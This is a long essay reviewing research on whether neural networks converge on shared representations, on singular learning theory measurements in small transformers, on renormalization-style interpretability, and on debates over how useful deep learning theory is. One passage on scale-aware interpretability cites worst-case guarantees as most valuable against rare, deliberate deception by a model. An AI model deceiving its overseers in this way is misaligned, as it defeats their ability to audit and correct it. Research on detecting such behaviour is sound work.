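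This leaves global convergence an open question, but the evidence for it is fragile. Two of the four model families had only three sizes each. In another family, BLOOMZ, the trend depended on whether the researchers clipped unusually large activations, as Huh and colleagues had done. At a middle layer, the correlation between CKA and model size was 0.70 with clipping and −1.00 with a simpler normalization. For neighbour overlap, the correlations were 0.84 and −0.92. So even the neighbour trend, which survived Gröger and colleagues' correction, can reverse depending on how activations are processed.

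### How fine is the agreement?

A collection of 1,024 pictures may contain only a few cars, so a car's nearest neighbour is likely to be another vehicle in any model's representation. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour may be a car seen from the same angle in a vision model, and a caption about the same make of car in a language model.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection. With k = 10 neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a 3-billion-weight language model fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on 15 million. Pairs of text models and pairs of image models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collections. The vision-language overlap also stayed stable when k grew in proportion to the collection. Shi and colleagues agree that much of the drop reflects the finer scale of the comparison,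 because ten neighbours out of 15 million are much closer than ten out of 1,024.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. On a standard set of labelled photographs, longer captions increased agreement between the two kinds of model until the captions reached 100 to 250 words. At that length, agreement measured by CKA, which mostly reflects a few broad patterns, was 83 to 92 percent of the agreement between two vision models. On a measure that ranks all the distances, it was only 51 to 58 percent.

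They found that the trend partly continued in newer language models when they measured ability by text prediction or common sense. But on tests of science, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, agreement with vision models levelled off for both base and post-trained models. This matters for frontier models, which mostly improve on their predecessors in abilities like these.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement between models is not only local. They connected all the inputs in each model by the shortest possible network of links (a minimum spanning tree) and counted how many links two models shared. This overlap rose with model size even after calibration. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, agreement fell and the trend with model size flattened.

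The tree is a weaker test of global structure than it seems, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 percent of the links shared by vision and language models. The tree's other links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but not clearly more often in larger models.

These studies suggest that vision and language models agree on broad groupings of inputs, and that two language models agree with each other on much more. There is little evidence that vision and language models are approaching the same detailed geometry.

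### Shared structure in the data

The simplest explanation for the agreement is that the models learn from data about the same world. Huh and colleagues give a mathematical version for an idealized case. Suppose that a model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. Its best representation f satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. If lightning and thunder occur together eight times as often as by chance, then so do their pictures and so do their sentences. The logarithm is 2.08 in both cases, so a vision model and a language model learn the same dot products. This is closely related to the theory in which symmetries of word co-occurrence produce the circle of months.

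Huh and colleagues illustrated the argument with colours. Representations derived from how often colours occur together in photographs had roughly the same layout as those from language models, and both resembled human judgements of which colours look alike.

The argument requires pictures and sentences to match one to one, which they don't in real data. Many captions fit one photograph, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech." Huh and colleagues expected such gaps to limit convergence, and Koepke and colleagues' results suggest that this limit matters in practice. The explanation also implies that models trained on unrelated data should not agree, and an experiment cited by Ziyin and Chuang found that they did not.

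### A bias in training

Shared data cannot be the whole explanation, because many different representations can produce the same output. In a deep linear network, for example, one layer can stretch the hidden activations and the next can undo the stretch. This changes the distances between the inputs' hidden activations but not the loss. Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures that could narrow the choice: models have to solve many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best solution, and training favours simple solutions.

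Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, identify a different cause in deep linear networks. Their note explains a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). Because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses small batches of data and steps of finite size, its average effect is approximately to minimize

loss + η · (average squared gradient for one example)

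where η is the learning rate. The second term is small, but it decides between solutions that have the same loss.

Consider two networks that must copy two independent, equally variable features, with equal random noise in the correct answers. Each network has two layers. Network A receives the features as they are, while network B receives the first one multiplied by 10. Let h₁ and h₂ be the sizes of the two features in network B's hidden layer. For solutions that treat the features separately, the second term is proportional to

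2(h₁² + h₂²) + 101(1/h₁² + 1/h₂²)

The first part of the sum comes from the second layer's gradient, and the second part comes from the first layer's. The number 101 is the total variance of B's inputs, 10² + 1². The sum is smallest when h₁ and h₂ are equal. In network A, the total variance is 2 instead of 101, and h₁ and h₂ are again equal. The two networks therefore arrange their inputs in the same way, apart from overall scale, even though their inputs differ.

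The general theorem covers networks of different widths and depths, and allows fixed linear layers before and after the trained part. At the minimum, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other perfectly, up to rotation and scale. Almost none of the solutions with the lowest loss have this property, so the match comes entirely from the bias of SGD. Ziyin and Chuang compare this bias to entropic forces in physics, which energy alone does not explain.

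They list several conditions that break the result. One is weight decay, which developers of language models commonly use. In the example, weight decay alone would make the first feature about 3.2 times as large as the second in network B's hidden layer, while the two would be the same size in network A's. Training with infinitely small steps also breaks the result, because the outcome then depends on the initial weights. Giving the two networks different transformations of the correct answers breaks it too.

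Weight decay can have the opposite effect when two networks see the same kind of input. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear networks to reproduce their inputs. With plain gradient descent, at every finite dataset size, none of the 48 pairs agreed closely on neighbours or distances. With weight decay, the pairs agreed reliably once the networks had about 4,000 examples. This is compatible with the theorem because weight decay selects one solution for each version of the data, while the bias of SGD can select the same representation for different versions.

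The proof shows that a training procedure can cause convergence, but not that it does so in transformers. It also predicts CKA scores of 1, while Ziyin and Chuang note that real models have scores of around 0.2. The hidden layers of their networks can all match because the middle layers do little meaningful computation, whereas a language model's layers perform different computations.

### Natural abstractions

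The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a broader claim about convergence, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It starts from the idea that an abstraction is a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant "far away". If X is the full state of that part and Y is something distant from it, a good summary s(X) satisfies

P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | s(X))

For a tank of gas, temperature and pressure are such a summary. The hypothesis combines three claims:

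1. Such summaries usually have far fewer dimensions than the systems they describe.
2. Most human concepts are summaries of this kind.
3. A wide range of learners, including AI systems, arrive at approximately the same ones.

*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's work, distinguishes this from a narrower mathematical proposal, the redundant information hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, abstractions are roughly the information that many separate parts of a system carry. Temperature is an example, because a thermometer gives much the same reading anywhere in the tank.

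If the third claim is true, researchers could expect an advanced AI system to have some of the concepts they care about. There is some evidence for the claim. Vision and language models agree on broad categories, and Huh and colleagues describe "Rosetta neurons" that respond to the same visual patterns in a range of vision models.

But these models are a narrow sample of possible learners. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's own introduction to the subject, warns that a system trained on pictures with English captions has an incentive to learn English-language abstractions. Its human-like concepts could come from the people who wrote the captions. The rival *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* predicts agreement only when learners have similar data, pressures and tasks, and few possible solutions. It points out that sharks and squid both hunt in the sea but have very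 different bodies, because only sharks inherited a spine. Today's language models learn from overlapping text and mostly do the same task, so their agreement fits both hypotheses. A better test would compare learners with little human-made data in common.

### Why similar geometry is weaker evidence than shared concepts

Suppose a vision model places sharks near dolphins because both appear against blue water, and a language model does so because both words appear near "ocean". The neighbours would match even if neither model had a concept of fish or of mammals. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that matching geometry does not settle what a representation is about and may partly reflect spurious correlations. It recommends studying what a model does with a representation in particular tasks.

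Even researchers who accept that different models learn similar representations disagree about what this means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share semantic structure but rejects the Platonic interpretation.

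Models can also have more in common than a geometric comparison of their representations suggests. Koepke and colleagues cite work in which models behave alike although their internal representations do not match. In that case, a low similarity score would not show that the models lack a common concept.

Stitching experiments come closer to testing for shared concepts, because one model has to use the other's representations. In one study that Huh and colleagues describe, researchers fitted a single linear map from a vision model's activations to the input of a language model. The language model could then describe pictures and answer questions about them fairly well. Because the map was fitted for this purpose, it may have created some of the correspondence. A stricter test would fit the map without any examples of a chosen concept, use it to carry that concept's direction from one model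 to the other, and check whether editing along that direction changes the second model's answers as expected.

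## Theory-derived measurements on trained transformers

Comparing models shows what they have in common, but a developer usually needs to know about one particular model. A theory can help by defining a quantity that researchers can measure on that model, such as a kernel computed from the trained network. Most such measurements on language models come from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book.

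### Counting the weights that matter

Let φ(w) be a Bayesian learner's starting probability for each setting w of the weights, before it updates on n examples. The free energy summarizes how well this learner predicts the examples:

F = −log ∫ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

Here Lₙ(w) is the average loss on the examples. If the integral covers only the region around one solution, F measures how probable that solution is after the update, with lower values meaning more probable. For large n,

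F ≈ n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n

where w₀ is the best setting in the region and λ is the learning coefficient. In a regular model, where the loss rises in every direction away from a single best setting, λ is half the number of weights, as *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states. Neural networks are not regular, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that λ is below half the number of weights whenever the best settings form a curve or a surface.

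The coefficient also describes how quickly good settings become scarce. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Take two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and three possible loss functions:

| Loss above the minimum | Settings below 0.01 | Settings below 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.8% | 0.008% | 1 |
| a² | 10% | 1% | 1/2 |
| (ab)² | 33% | 5.6% | 1/2 |

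The loss a² + b² is low only when both weights are near zero, while a² depends on just one of them. The loss (ab)² is that of a tiny linear network, y = abx, that should always output zero. It does so if either weight is zero, so its best settings form a cross. As the loss threshold tightens, the share of settings that meet it falls slightly more slowly for (ab)² than for a², by a logarithmic factor that λ does not include. Twice the coefficient λ therefore acts as an effective number of weights.

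If two solutions have the same loss, the simpler one, with the lower coefficient, is more probable. A difference of 1 in the coefficient makes it about 10,000 times more probable after 10,000 examples. If the losses differ, the more probable solution can change as data accumulate. For example, a simple solution might have a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and a complex one a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 50. By the formula, the simple solution is more probable up to about 43,000 examples and the complex one after that. Hoogland bases his case for safety research on this link between data and geometry. If the data shape a network's internal structure through the geometry of the loss, measuring the geometry might reveal the structure.

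### Sampling near the trained weights

Nobody can integrate over all the weights of a language model. Researchers instead estimate a local learning coefficient, which *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) defines by the same volume, restricted to a small ball around one minimum. They start at the trained weights w* and take many small steps. Each step combines gradient descent, random noise and a pull back towards w*. Over time, this procedure visits each setting with a probability proportional to

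exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

where a smaller β means more noise and a larger γ means a stronger pull. The estimate is the average rise in loss, suitably scaled:

λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*))

A one-weight example shows why this works. If the loss is w² and the pull is weak, the loss rises by 1/(2nβ) on average, so the estimate is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the average rise is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4. Both match the theoretical coefficients. The noise moves the weight further in the flatter w⁴ valley but raises the loss less.

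In a large network, researchers have no such check. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that without known values, it is hard to tell whether the sampling has converged, and tuning its settings is demanding. The paper gives an algorithm for finding the exact coefficient of any polynomial in two variables. Theorists also have exact formulas for deep linear networks and for factor analysis, a standard statistical model covered in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025), but not for a full transformer trained on text.

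### Stages of training and specialized heads

Timaeus, a research organization that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, has led most of the work applying the theory to language models. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that small transformers learn to use their context in distinct stages, which researchers can locate by tracking the local geometry of the loss during training. The method doesn't require a prior guess about what the model is learning, but researchers still have to examine the model to determine what each stage consists of.

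Another 2024 study let the weights of one attention head vary while holding the rest of the network fixed, which gives each head its own coefficient. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), this showed how heads differentiate and specialize as a language model trains. The main model had 3 million weights and two layers of eight heads each, with no MLPs. Two heads in its second layer were induction heads, which continue earlier patterns. The other six mostly helped predict common phrases. The researchers confirmed those roles by ablation, switching off a head to see which predictions got worse.

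A coefficient is a single number, so it can show that a head is becoming more complex but not what the head is for. To learn that, researchers have to connect heads to particular patterns in the text.

### Responses to shifts in the data

A magnet's susceptibility measures how strongly its magnetization responds to a weak magnetic field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, defined a similar quantity for networks. In place of the field, they consider a small change in the training data, such as replacing a fraction h of ordinary text with computer code. The response is the resulting change in some property φ of the network, averaged over the Bayesian learner's weights:

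χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, evaluated at h = 0

Measuring this directly would mean training again on slightly different data. However, physicists can calculate how a system responds to a weak push from its random fluctuations without the push. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, explain the equivalent result for Bayesian learning:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here ΔL is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the usual text, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. Researchers can therefore sample weights near the trained ones and reuse the samples for many changes to the data.

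To study one head, Baker and colleagues let φ be the rise in overall loss when only that head's weights move. They also consider changes to the data as small as a single token in its context. Suppose that three samples of a head's weights raise the overall loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and raise the loss on one token, relative to the average token, by 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The covariance between the two sets of increases is 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. Moving the head's weights raises the loss on this token more than on the average token, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head makes the token less likely.

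Baker and colleagues measured these values in the 3-million-weight model for 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections. They then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in each layer.

| Pattern | Share of variation, first layer | Share of variation, second layer | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 99.1% | Where words begin and end |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.4% | Repeated sequences, compared with word endings |
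| 3 | 0.7% | 0.1% | Closing brackets, less clearly |

In the first pattern, all the heads respond alike. In the second, the heads that earlier ablations had assigned to the induction circuit have one sign, and all the others have the opposite sign. If the signs were random, this split would occur in a given layer about once in 127 tries. It appeared in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starts. This is good evidence that the measurement detects real structure, even though the second pattern accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation.

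Susceptibilities and ablation group heads similarly but differ on which tokens each head affects. For individual tokens, susceptibilities barely correlate with the change in loss when a head is removed. Baker and colleagues take this weak correlation as a sign that the new measurement is not redundant.

### Clusters of tokens

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, moved to Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million weights. For each of 780,000 tokens in context, they listed every head's susceptibility. They looked for groups of tokens with similar lists and found 510 they could interpret. One contains the exponent 2 in algebra, another contains words such as "thus" and "therefore", and a third contains opening brackets in multiple-choice questions. The model also separates uses of the same token, so a full stop inside a number falls in a different group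 from one that ends a sentence.

To explain the clusters, the theory describes text as a mixture of patterns, each linking certain contexts to certain continuations. A token's list of susceptibilities is then a weighted sum of the model's responses to these patterns. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, and therefore similar lists. Distinctions that the model does not respond to drop out of the sum, so the clusters should show which distinctions it has learned. But calculating the patterns would require the true probability of every continuation in every context, so the link between any particular cluster and pattern remains a hypothesis.

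Gordon and colleagues checked the clusters against sparse autoencoders and found a matching latent for half of them. The autoencoders were trained on a different model, Pythia-70M, so some of the agreement reflects patterns that both models learned. This support is modest because some matches may be due to chance. The clusters also remained coherent in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, so distinctions from the small model persist in models 100 times as large. This result doesn't show what else the larger models distinguish.

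Retraining provides a more direct test. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities in reverse, to work out which changes to the training data should produce a desired internal structure. In 3-million-weight language models, reweighting the data this way could speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit. Susceptibilities therefore predict some effects of data changes on ordinary training, at least for one well-known circuit in a very small model.

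For modular addition, Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery found that the estimated learning coefficient tracks the complexity of the learned algorithm and distinguishes networks that generalize from networks that memorize. Timaeus reports that it has scaled its main techniques to models with billions of weights. Compute is still an obstacle for susceptibilities, because each attention head needs its own sampling run. Nearly all the language-model results come from Timaeus and its collaborators, so independent replication would be very valuable.

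Even at a larger scale, these methods would give an indirect view of representations. They show which tokens depend on a head's weights in similar ways, but not how the activations encode a month or a place, or whether a later layer uses that information.

### The dispute over the theory

Critics mostly accept that these experiments measure something useful but doubt that singular learning theory explains the results. Daniel Murfet of Timaeus and Kaarel Hänni argued about this in 2026 in the comments on Lawrence Chan's post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*.

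They agree that Bayesian learning differs from gradient descent. A Bayesian learner weighs all settings of the weights at once, while gradient descent follows one path. Hänni, writing as kh, had already explained the difference in 2024 in *kh's Shortform*. If two craters in a loss landscape look identical near the bottom but a long valley leads into one of them, gradient descent will end up in that one far more often, although the local learning coefficients are the same. Hänni thinks that real networks mostly learn structures they can build in small steps, each of which lowers the loss.

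Murfet concedes that the theory does not explain why networks trained by gradient descent generalize. It does show that a Bayesian learner with a very large model need not generalize badly. He expects the Bayesian probabilities of different regions to turn out to govern much of what gradient descent does, but says this work remains to be done. Simon Pepin Lehalleur, replying to Hänni's 2024 post, denies that anyone equates Bayesian learning with gradient descent outside toy models. He hopes to find the geometric quantities that control which structures form, with the local coefficient as the most important.

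This gap weakens explanations of training more than it weakens measurements on a finished model. The local coefficient depends only on the loss around the trained weights, not on how the network reached them. A susceptibility is less reliable as a forecast, because it describes how a Bayesian learner would respond to new data. This is why the retraining experiments in *Patterning* matter.

Murfet and Hänni disagree more sharply about data. For a network of fixed size, the formula for F becomes exact as the number of examples goes to infinity. Hänni objects that this is the opposite of the overparameterized case, in which a network has more weights than it needs to fit its data. He adds that generalizing means guessing correctly from few examples. Murfet answers that the theory is not about an infinite limit in the way infinite-width theories are. He says that physicists and statisticians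 routinely apply such approximations to finite systems, and that only experiments can show where they hold.

Hänni's main question is whether the terms that the formula omits are smaller than the ones it keeps. If one solution's coefficient is 100 lower than another's, then with a million examples its free energy is lower by 100 × log(1,000,000), or about 1,380. In a network with 3 million weights, an omitted term that differed between the solutions by just 0.001 per weight would shift the comparison by 3,000, which could reverse the result. Hänni guesses that networks usually start to generalize before the kept terms become larger than the omitted ones. Neither side has settled this for a realistic network.

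*Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* tests the formula on two solvable cases. One is the mean-field theory of modular addition, in which the free energy comes from the spread of many neurons and not from the region around a single solution. In the other, a network approximates a matrix by a product of two narrower matrices. The formula requires some of the matrix's singular values to be exactly zero and the others to be clearly larger. In real networks, they tend to shrink gradually, in which case the formula mispredicts how free energy grows with data. Vaintrob adds that guaranteeing the formula's accuracy could take exponentially many examples in the worst case.

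Gerraty disputes an argument of this last kind. In some two-layer networks, the coefficient stops growing once the hidden layer is wide enough, so a minimum data requirement based on it need not grow with width either. This removes one reason to expect an exponential requirement, but it doesn't show that a realistic amount of data is enough.

The estimator is also disputed. Hänni would not be surprised if its values were far from the theoretical coefficient. Vaintrob maka stronger claim, that in the cases of interest the values do not change with the amount of data even approximately as the theory predicts. He still praises the Timaeus experiments. In his view, λ̂ is a heat capacity, a thermodynamic quantity that is meaningful whether or not the formula for F applies. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a fuller version of his argument, attributes the errors to the very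 large number of weights in a network.

Vaintrob's reading currently fits the evidence best. The match between susceptibilities and the induction circuit does not depend on λ being the exact coefficient, because the covariance formula holds for any φ. But the sampling may be inaccurate. Baker and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method and say the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood.

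### One step of coarse-graining

Researchers have also proposed to build interpretability tools from renormalization, the physicists' method for describing a system at successively coarser scales. A row of magnetic spins shows how one step works. Each spin s is +1 or −1, and neighbours tend to agree:

p(s) ∝ exp(K Σ sᵢsᵢ₊₁)

To coarse-grain the row, remove every second spin by adding up the probabilities for its two possible values. The spin between s₁ and s₃ contributes

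exp(K(s₁ + s₃)) + exp(−K(s₁ + s₃))

This equals 2 cosh(2K) if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they differ. The remaining spins therefore form a row of the same kind, with a new strength

K′ = ½ log cosh(2K)

If K starts at 1, repeated steps reduce it to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and then 0.01. Distant spins are nearly independent, so a large-scale description can ignore the interaction. Physicists call a quantity irrelevant if it shrinks this way and relevant if it grows.

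The step gives a simple and exact result because the row is one-dimensional. On a two-dimensional grid, the same procedure creates direct interactions between distant spins. Dropping those interactions keeps the description simple but makes it inexact. Finding a useful way to coarse-grain a system is therefore part of the problem, and a network has no obvious equivalent of the distance between spins.

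### Bounding what an interpretation leaves out

Every interpretation of a large model discards detail. A sparse autoencoder, for example, reconstructs activations imperfectly, and nobody can guarantee that the missing part is harmless. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want tools that come with a bound of roughly this form:

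|X(coarse description + discarded detail) − X(coarse description)| ≤ ε

X is a behaviour that matters for safety, and ε is the largest change that the discarded detail could cause. Such a tool would take a model's features, a cutoff scale for fine detail, and the behaviours to preserve. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on those behaviours, and the bound ε.

The paper distinguishes the coarse-graining that a network does itself from the coarse-graining that researchers impose on it. Its clearest example of a network doing its own is image generators that start from noise and add progressively finer detail. Researchers impose coarse-graining when they choose the dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder, since a larger dictionary can split a general "scientist" latent into separate latents for Einstein and Turing. A good tool would describe the network at the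 scales at which it has learned structure.

This research agenda does not report a bound for any trained model. It proposes a toy model of how features combine across scales, to play the role that the toy model of superposition played for sparse autoencoders, and then a general tool based on it. Both are left for future work. The agenda builds on existing results, including Lin's kernel features, autoencoders with nested levels of detail, and the susceptibilities of Baker and colleagues. None of these supplies the guarantee. An earlier post, *Renormalization Redux*, describes promising experiments in which renormalization improved on the kernel limit for handwritten digits, but warns that the results are unlikely to carry over to tasks that require richer learning.

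Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that the right scales may be hard to find, that the tool may require too much compute to run on the largest models, and that bounds proved in ideal cases may weaken in real ones. A network might also have features like those quantities in physics that shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour.

Choosing X is also difficult. The average loss would not work, because rare behaviour barely affects it, so the developer would have to choose in advance an X that captures the danger. According to the paper, the first achievable bounds are also likely to be probabilistic, whereas a worst-case guarantee would be most valuable against rare, deliberate deception.

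A commenter on *Renormalization Redux* doubted that the approach could handle specialized parts. The commenter asked whether it could find a tiger's tissues from chemical data taken at every point in the animal, or only the tiger's overall thermodynamics. The reply's example was semiconductors, where physicists average over the regular crystal but treat the nearest impurities one by one. An account of a language model might combine a few specific circuits with an averaged background in the same way. Nobody has yet shown that a trained transformer divides this way.

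## The record of use in interpretability, alignment and model training

If physics-style theory revealed what trained models represent, the people who build and inspect those models would presumably use it, so their opinions and habits are weak evidence of whether it does. The evidence is weak partly because companies rarely publish how they train their models, which leaves outsiders to rely on private conversations and on statements by people with a stake in the answer. Engineers can also follow a rule for years without caring that it came from a theory, and a theory can be correct long before anyone finds a use for it.

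### Chan's review

The most detailed critical verdict is Lawrence Chan's *Quick Paper Review* (April 2026), a response to the paper by Simon and colleagues. He writes that the people building AI systems are pessimistic about theory, that most academics are too, and that all but three or four groups in independent AI safety research have given up on it. Chan thinks the paper makes a good case that there will be some theory of deep learning, but a weaker case that this theory will be broad or useful.

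Chan's main complaint is that researchers have mostly used the theory to produce more theory, which explains facts they already knew. This is a little too harsh, because the theory has also made correct predictions. Storan and colleagues knew from theory which higher harmonics to look for in a large model's representation of the night sky, and found them. Cagnetta and colleagues derived the slope of a loss curve from measurements that did not include that slope. But Chan is right that uses are scarce, since a correct prediction is not yet a use.

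His report that engineers get little help from such theories, apart from µP, is hard to weigh because he doesn't say how many engineers he asked or where they work. Imbue's announcement of the paper by Simon and colleagues gives a different impression, saying that µP is "now used in production-scale LLM training". But it names no company, and Imbue funds the research. The best evidence is the paper's own concession that people still discover training methods largely by trial and error, and that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

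Chan's last objection is that learning mechanics does not try to recover the algorithms that any particular network has learned, so it cannot serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one. Simon and colleagues would probably agree, since they set out to predict averages. They would add that other fields can do the auditing, and that a theory of training could help them.

### The 2016 result behind the pessimism

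Chan explains his low expectations in *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026). Until 2016, theorists mostly tried to prove generalization bounds, which guarantee that a network will do about as well on new data as on its training data if the set of functions it could have learned is simple enough. Zhang and colleagues then trained standard image networks on pictures with randomly assigned labels. The networks memorized the labels in a small dataset almost perfectly, and training took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the correct labels.

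Measures of simplicity that ignore the data cannot explain why the same networks generalize when the labels are correct. A commenter objected that textbooks already contained bounds that depend on the function a network learns, and that these avoid the problem. Either way, the result is not evidence against mean-field theory or µP, which concern different questions.

### What changed Chan's mind

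Three days after his review, Chan published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had judged the work on infinitely wide networks mainly by the kernel limit, in which features stay fixed. He knew about µP but credited it to one brilliant person, Greg Yang. Conversations with Dmitry Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni led him back to the older papers, where he learned that a team at Google Brain had already worked out how signals travel through random networks, that Yang had collaborated with one of its members, and that the team's results included special cases of Yang's main theorem.

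Chan concluded that the field has at least one tradition in which researchers build on each other's results and make falsifiable predictions that succeed in practice. He used to shrug and suggest superposition or singular learning theory when mathematically inclined newcomers asked him what to study. He now plans to suggest mean-field theory and Yang's work first.

Chan still maintained his larger claim that theorists are far from explaining why large networks trained by gradient descent generalize, why particular architectures work, or which features a network learns. When a commenter doubted that µP could lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, Chan agreed. He had brought it up only to answer the argument that theory has produced nothing of value.

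So Chan's reversal is evidence that the theory is making progress, but not that it has made progress on explaining what models represent. The reversal also shows how easily such verdicts can be overturned. Chan was a well-informed critic but had missed an entire line of research, partly because two bodies of work are both called "mean-field theory".

### Would early physicists have understood the sun?

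Vaintrob defended theory in a comment on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. He imagined people in the early twentieth century fearing that the sun would destroy the earth. Physicists then had some useful idealizations, a good account of the hydrogen atom and a few limits in which the equations became simple, but none of these came close to explaining the sun. He argued that a critic would have been mistaken to conclude that physics was on the wrong track, because theories tend to explain only tiny fractions of what people observe until enough pieces are in place. Vaintrob thinks that sparse autoencoders, infinite-width limits and solved tasks such as modular addition could be such pieces.

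Chan replied that physicists understood the sun much better by the 1930s than theorists understand deep learning now. They knew that it consists of hydrogen and helium, and that a helium nucleus weighs about 0.7 percent less than four hydrogen nuclei. They suspected that the missing mass was the source of the sun's energy. They had charted how the mass, brightness and temperature of stars are related, and worked out what kinds of remnant a star might leave behind.

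Deep learning theory has scaling laws comparable to the charts of stars, and perhaps infinite-width limits comparable to the remnants. Chan sees almost no counterpart to knowledge of the sun's composition or energy source, which would be an account of how training produces a capable system. He prefers a comparison with Lord Kelvin, who calculated in the nineteenth century that the sun was about 20 million years old. Kelvin could not have corrected this figure by working harder, because he didn't know about nuclear energy.

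Vaintrob is right that failing to explain a whole system does not discredit a partial theory. But his analogy only shows that a theory can recover from a poor start, and Kelvin's case shows that some theories need an idea from elsewhere. Chan himself wants much more research on theory. He asks anyone who hopes to explain large parts of deep learning to either name a new insight, like relativity or quantum mechanics in physics, or produce interesting experimental results. He thinks the proponents of singular learning theory and of computational mechanics, the approach behind the work on belief states, have such insights.

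### Local theories and levels of description

Simon and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They accept that a first-principles account of large language models will take considerable time, and hope that "local theories" of single parts will be useful sooner. Their examples are scaling laws, rules for hyperparameters, kernel methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, and several optimizers. These support their argument as far as training is concerned, but only the kernel methods give a developer information about one particular model, and they show which training examples mattered, not what the model encodes.

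Proponents of learning mechanics answer the objection that only a model's high-level behaviour matters by saying that people can study the same network at several levels. In their analogy, learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability is its biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals is its psychology. They compare these to the neuroscientist David Marr's levels for any computing system: the physical device, the algorithm it runs, and the problem it solves.

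The analogy is reasonable, but it puts the theory far from the questions that worry people about AI. Its proponents themselves place learning mechanics at the level farthest from a model's goals, with interpretability in between. A physicist of deep learning who wants to help answer questions about goals therefore has to help interpretability researchers first.

Simon and colleagues also concede that their theory will be too low-level to answer important questions of meaning on its own. They ask the reader to write a function that tells dogs from cats using a picture's pixels. Nobody can, which is why people invented deep learning. If the concept "cat" has no compact formula, a theory made of compact formulas will have trouble referring to it.

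Neural collapse, an example from the same paper, shows that a theory can describe representations precisely while leaving out their content. After a network learns to classify images, its final activations for each category cluster tightly around their average. These averages form a regular simplex, the shape that generalizes the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron. Theorists have explained this arrangement as the one that minimizes the loss when training includes a little weight decay. With ten categories, the cosine between any two averages, measured from their common centre, is −1/9. The average for cats is therefore as far from the average for dogs as from the average for trucks, and the theory would be the same if the categories were renamed.

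The theory of word statistics does better, because it starts from real text and places April next to May. But researchers choose the twelve words already knowing they are months, so the theory predicts the shape of a family of concepts once somebody has listed its members.

Physics has often helped biology by providing instruments. Physicists explained how X-rays scatter from regular structures, which let researchers determine the shape of DNA, but it took biological experiments to establish that DNA carries genes. Simon and colleagues make a similar point about electromagnetism and the optical tools it made possible. The closest counterparts in deep learning are measurements such as susceptibilities and the eigenvectors of a trained network's kernel. Researchers have tried these mostly on small models, so the hope that they will help in the same way is still largely untested.

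### Does theory supply the vocabulary?

Theory could also help by giving interpretability researchers better concepts. The terms "lazy" and "rich" learning came from theory, and they let researchers ask whether a network's representations changed at all during training. Chan grants that µP helps a little in this way by discouraging people from treating the kernel limit as a model of real networks, but he doubts that many safety researchers treated it that way.

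Much of the influence has run from interpretability to theory. Simon and colleagues credit interpretability researchers with discovering induction heads, the waves in networks that do arithmetic, and the curved shapes of some concepts, all of which theorists then set out to explain. They also list four assumptions that interpretability researchers rely on, often without stating them. They hope theory will establish when each assumption holds, but still list this as an open problem.

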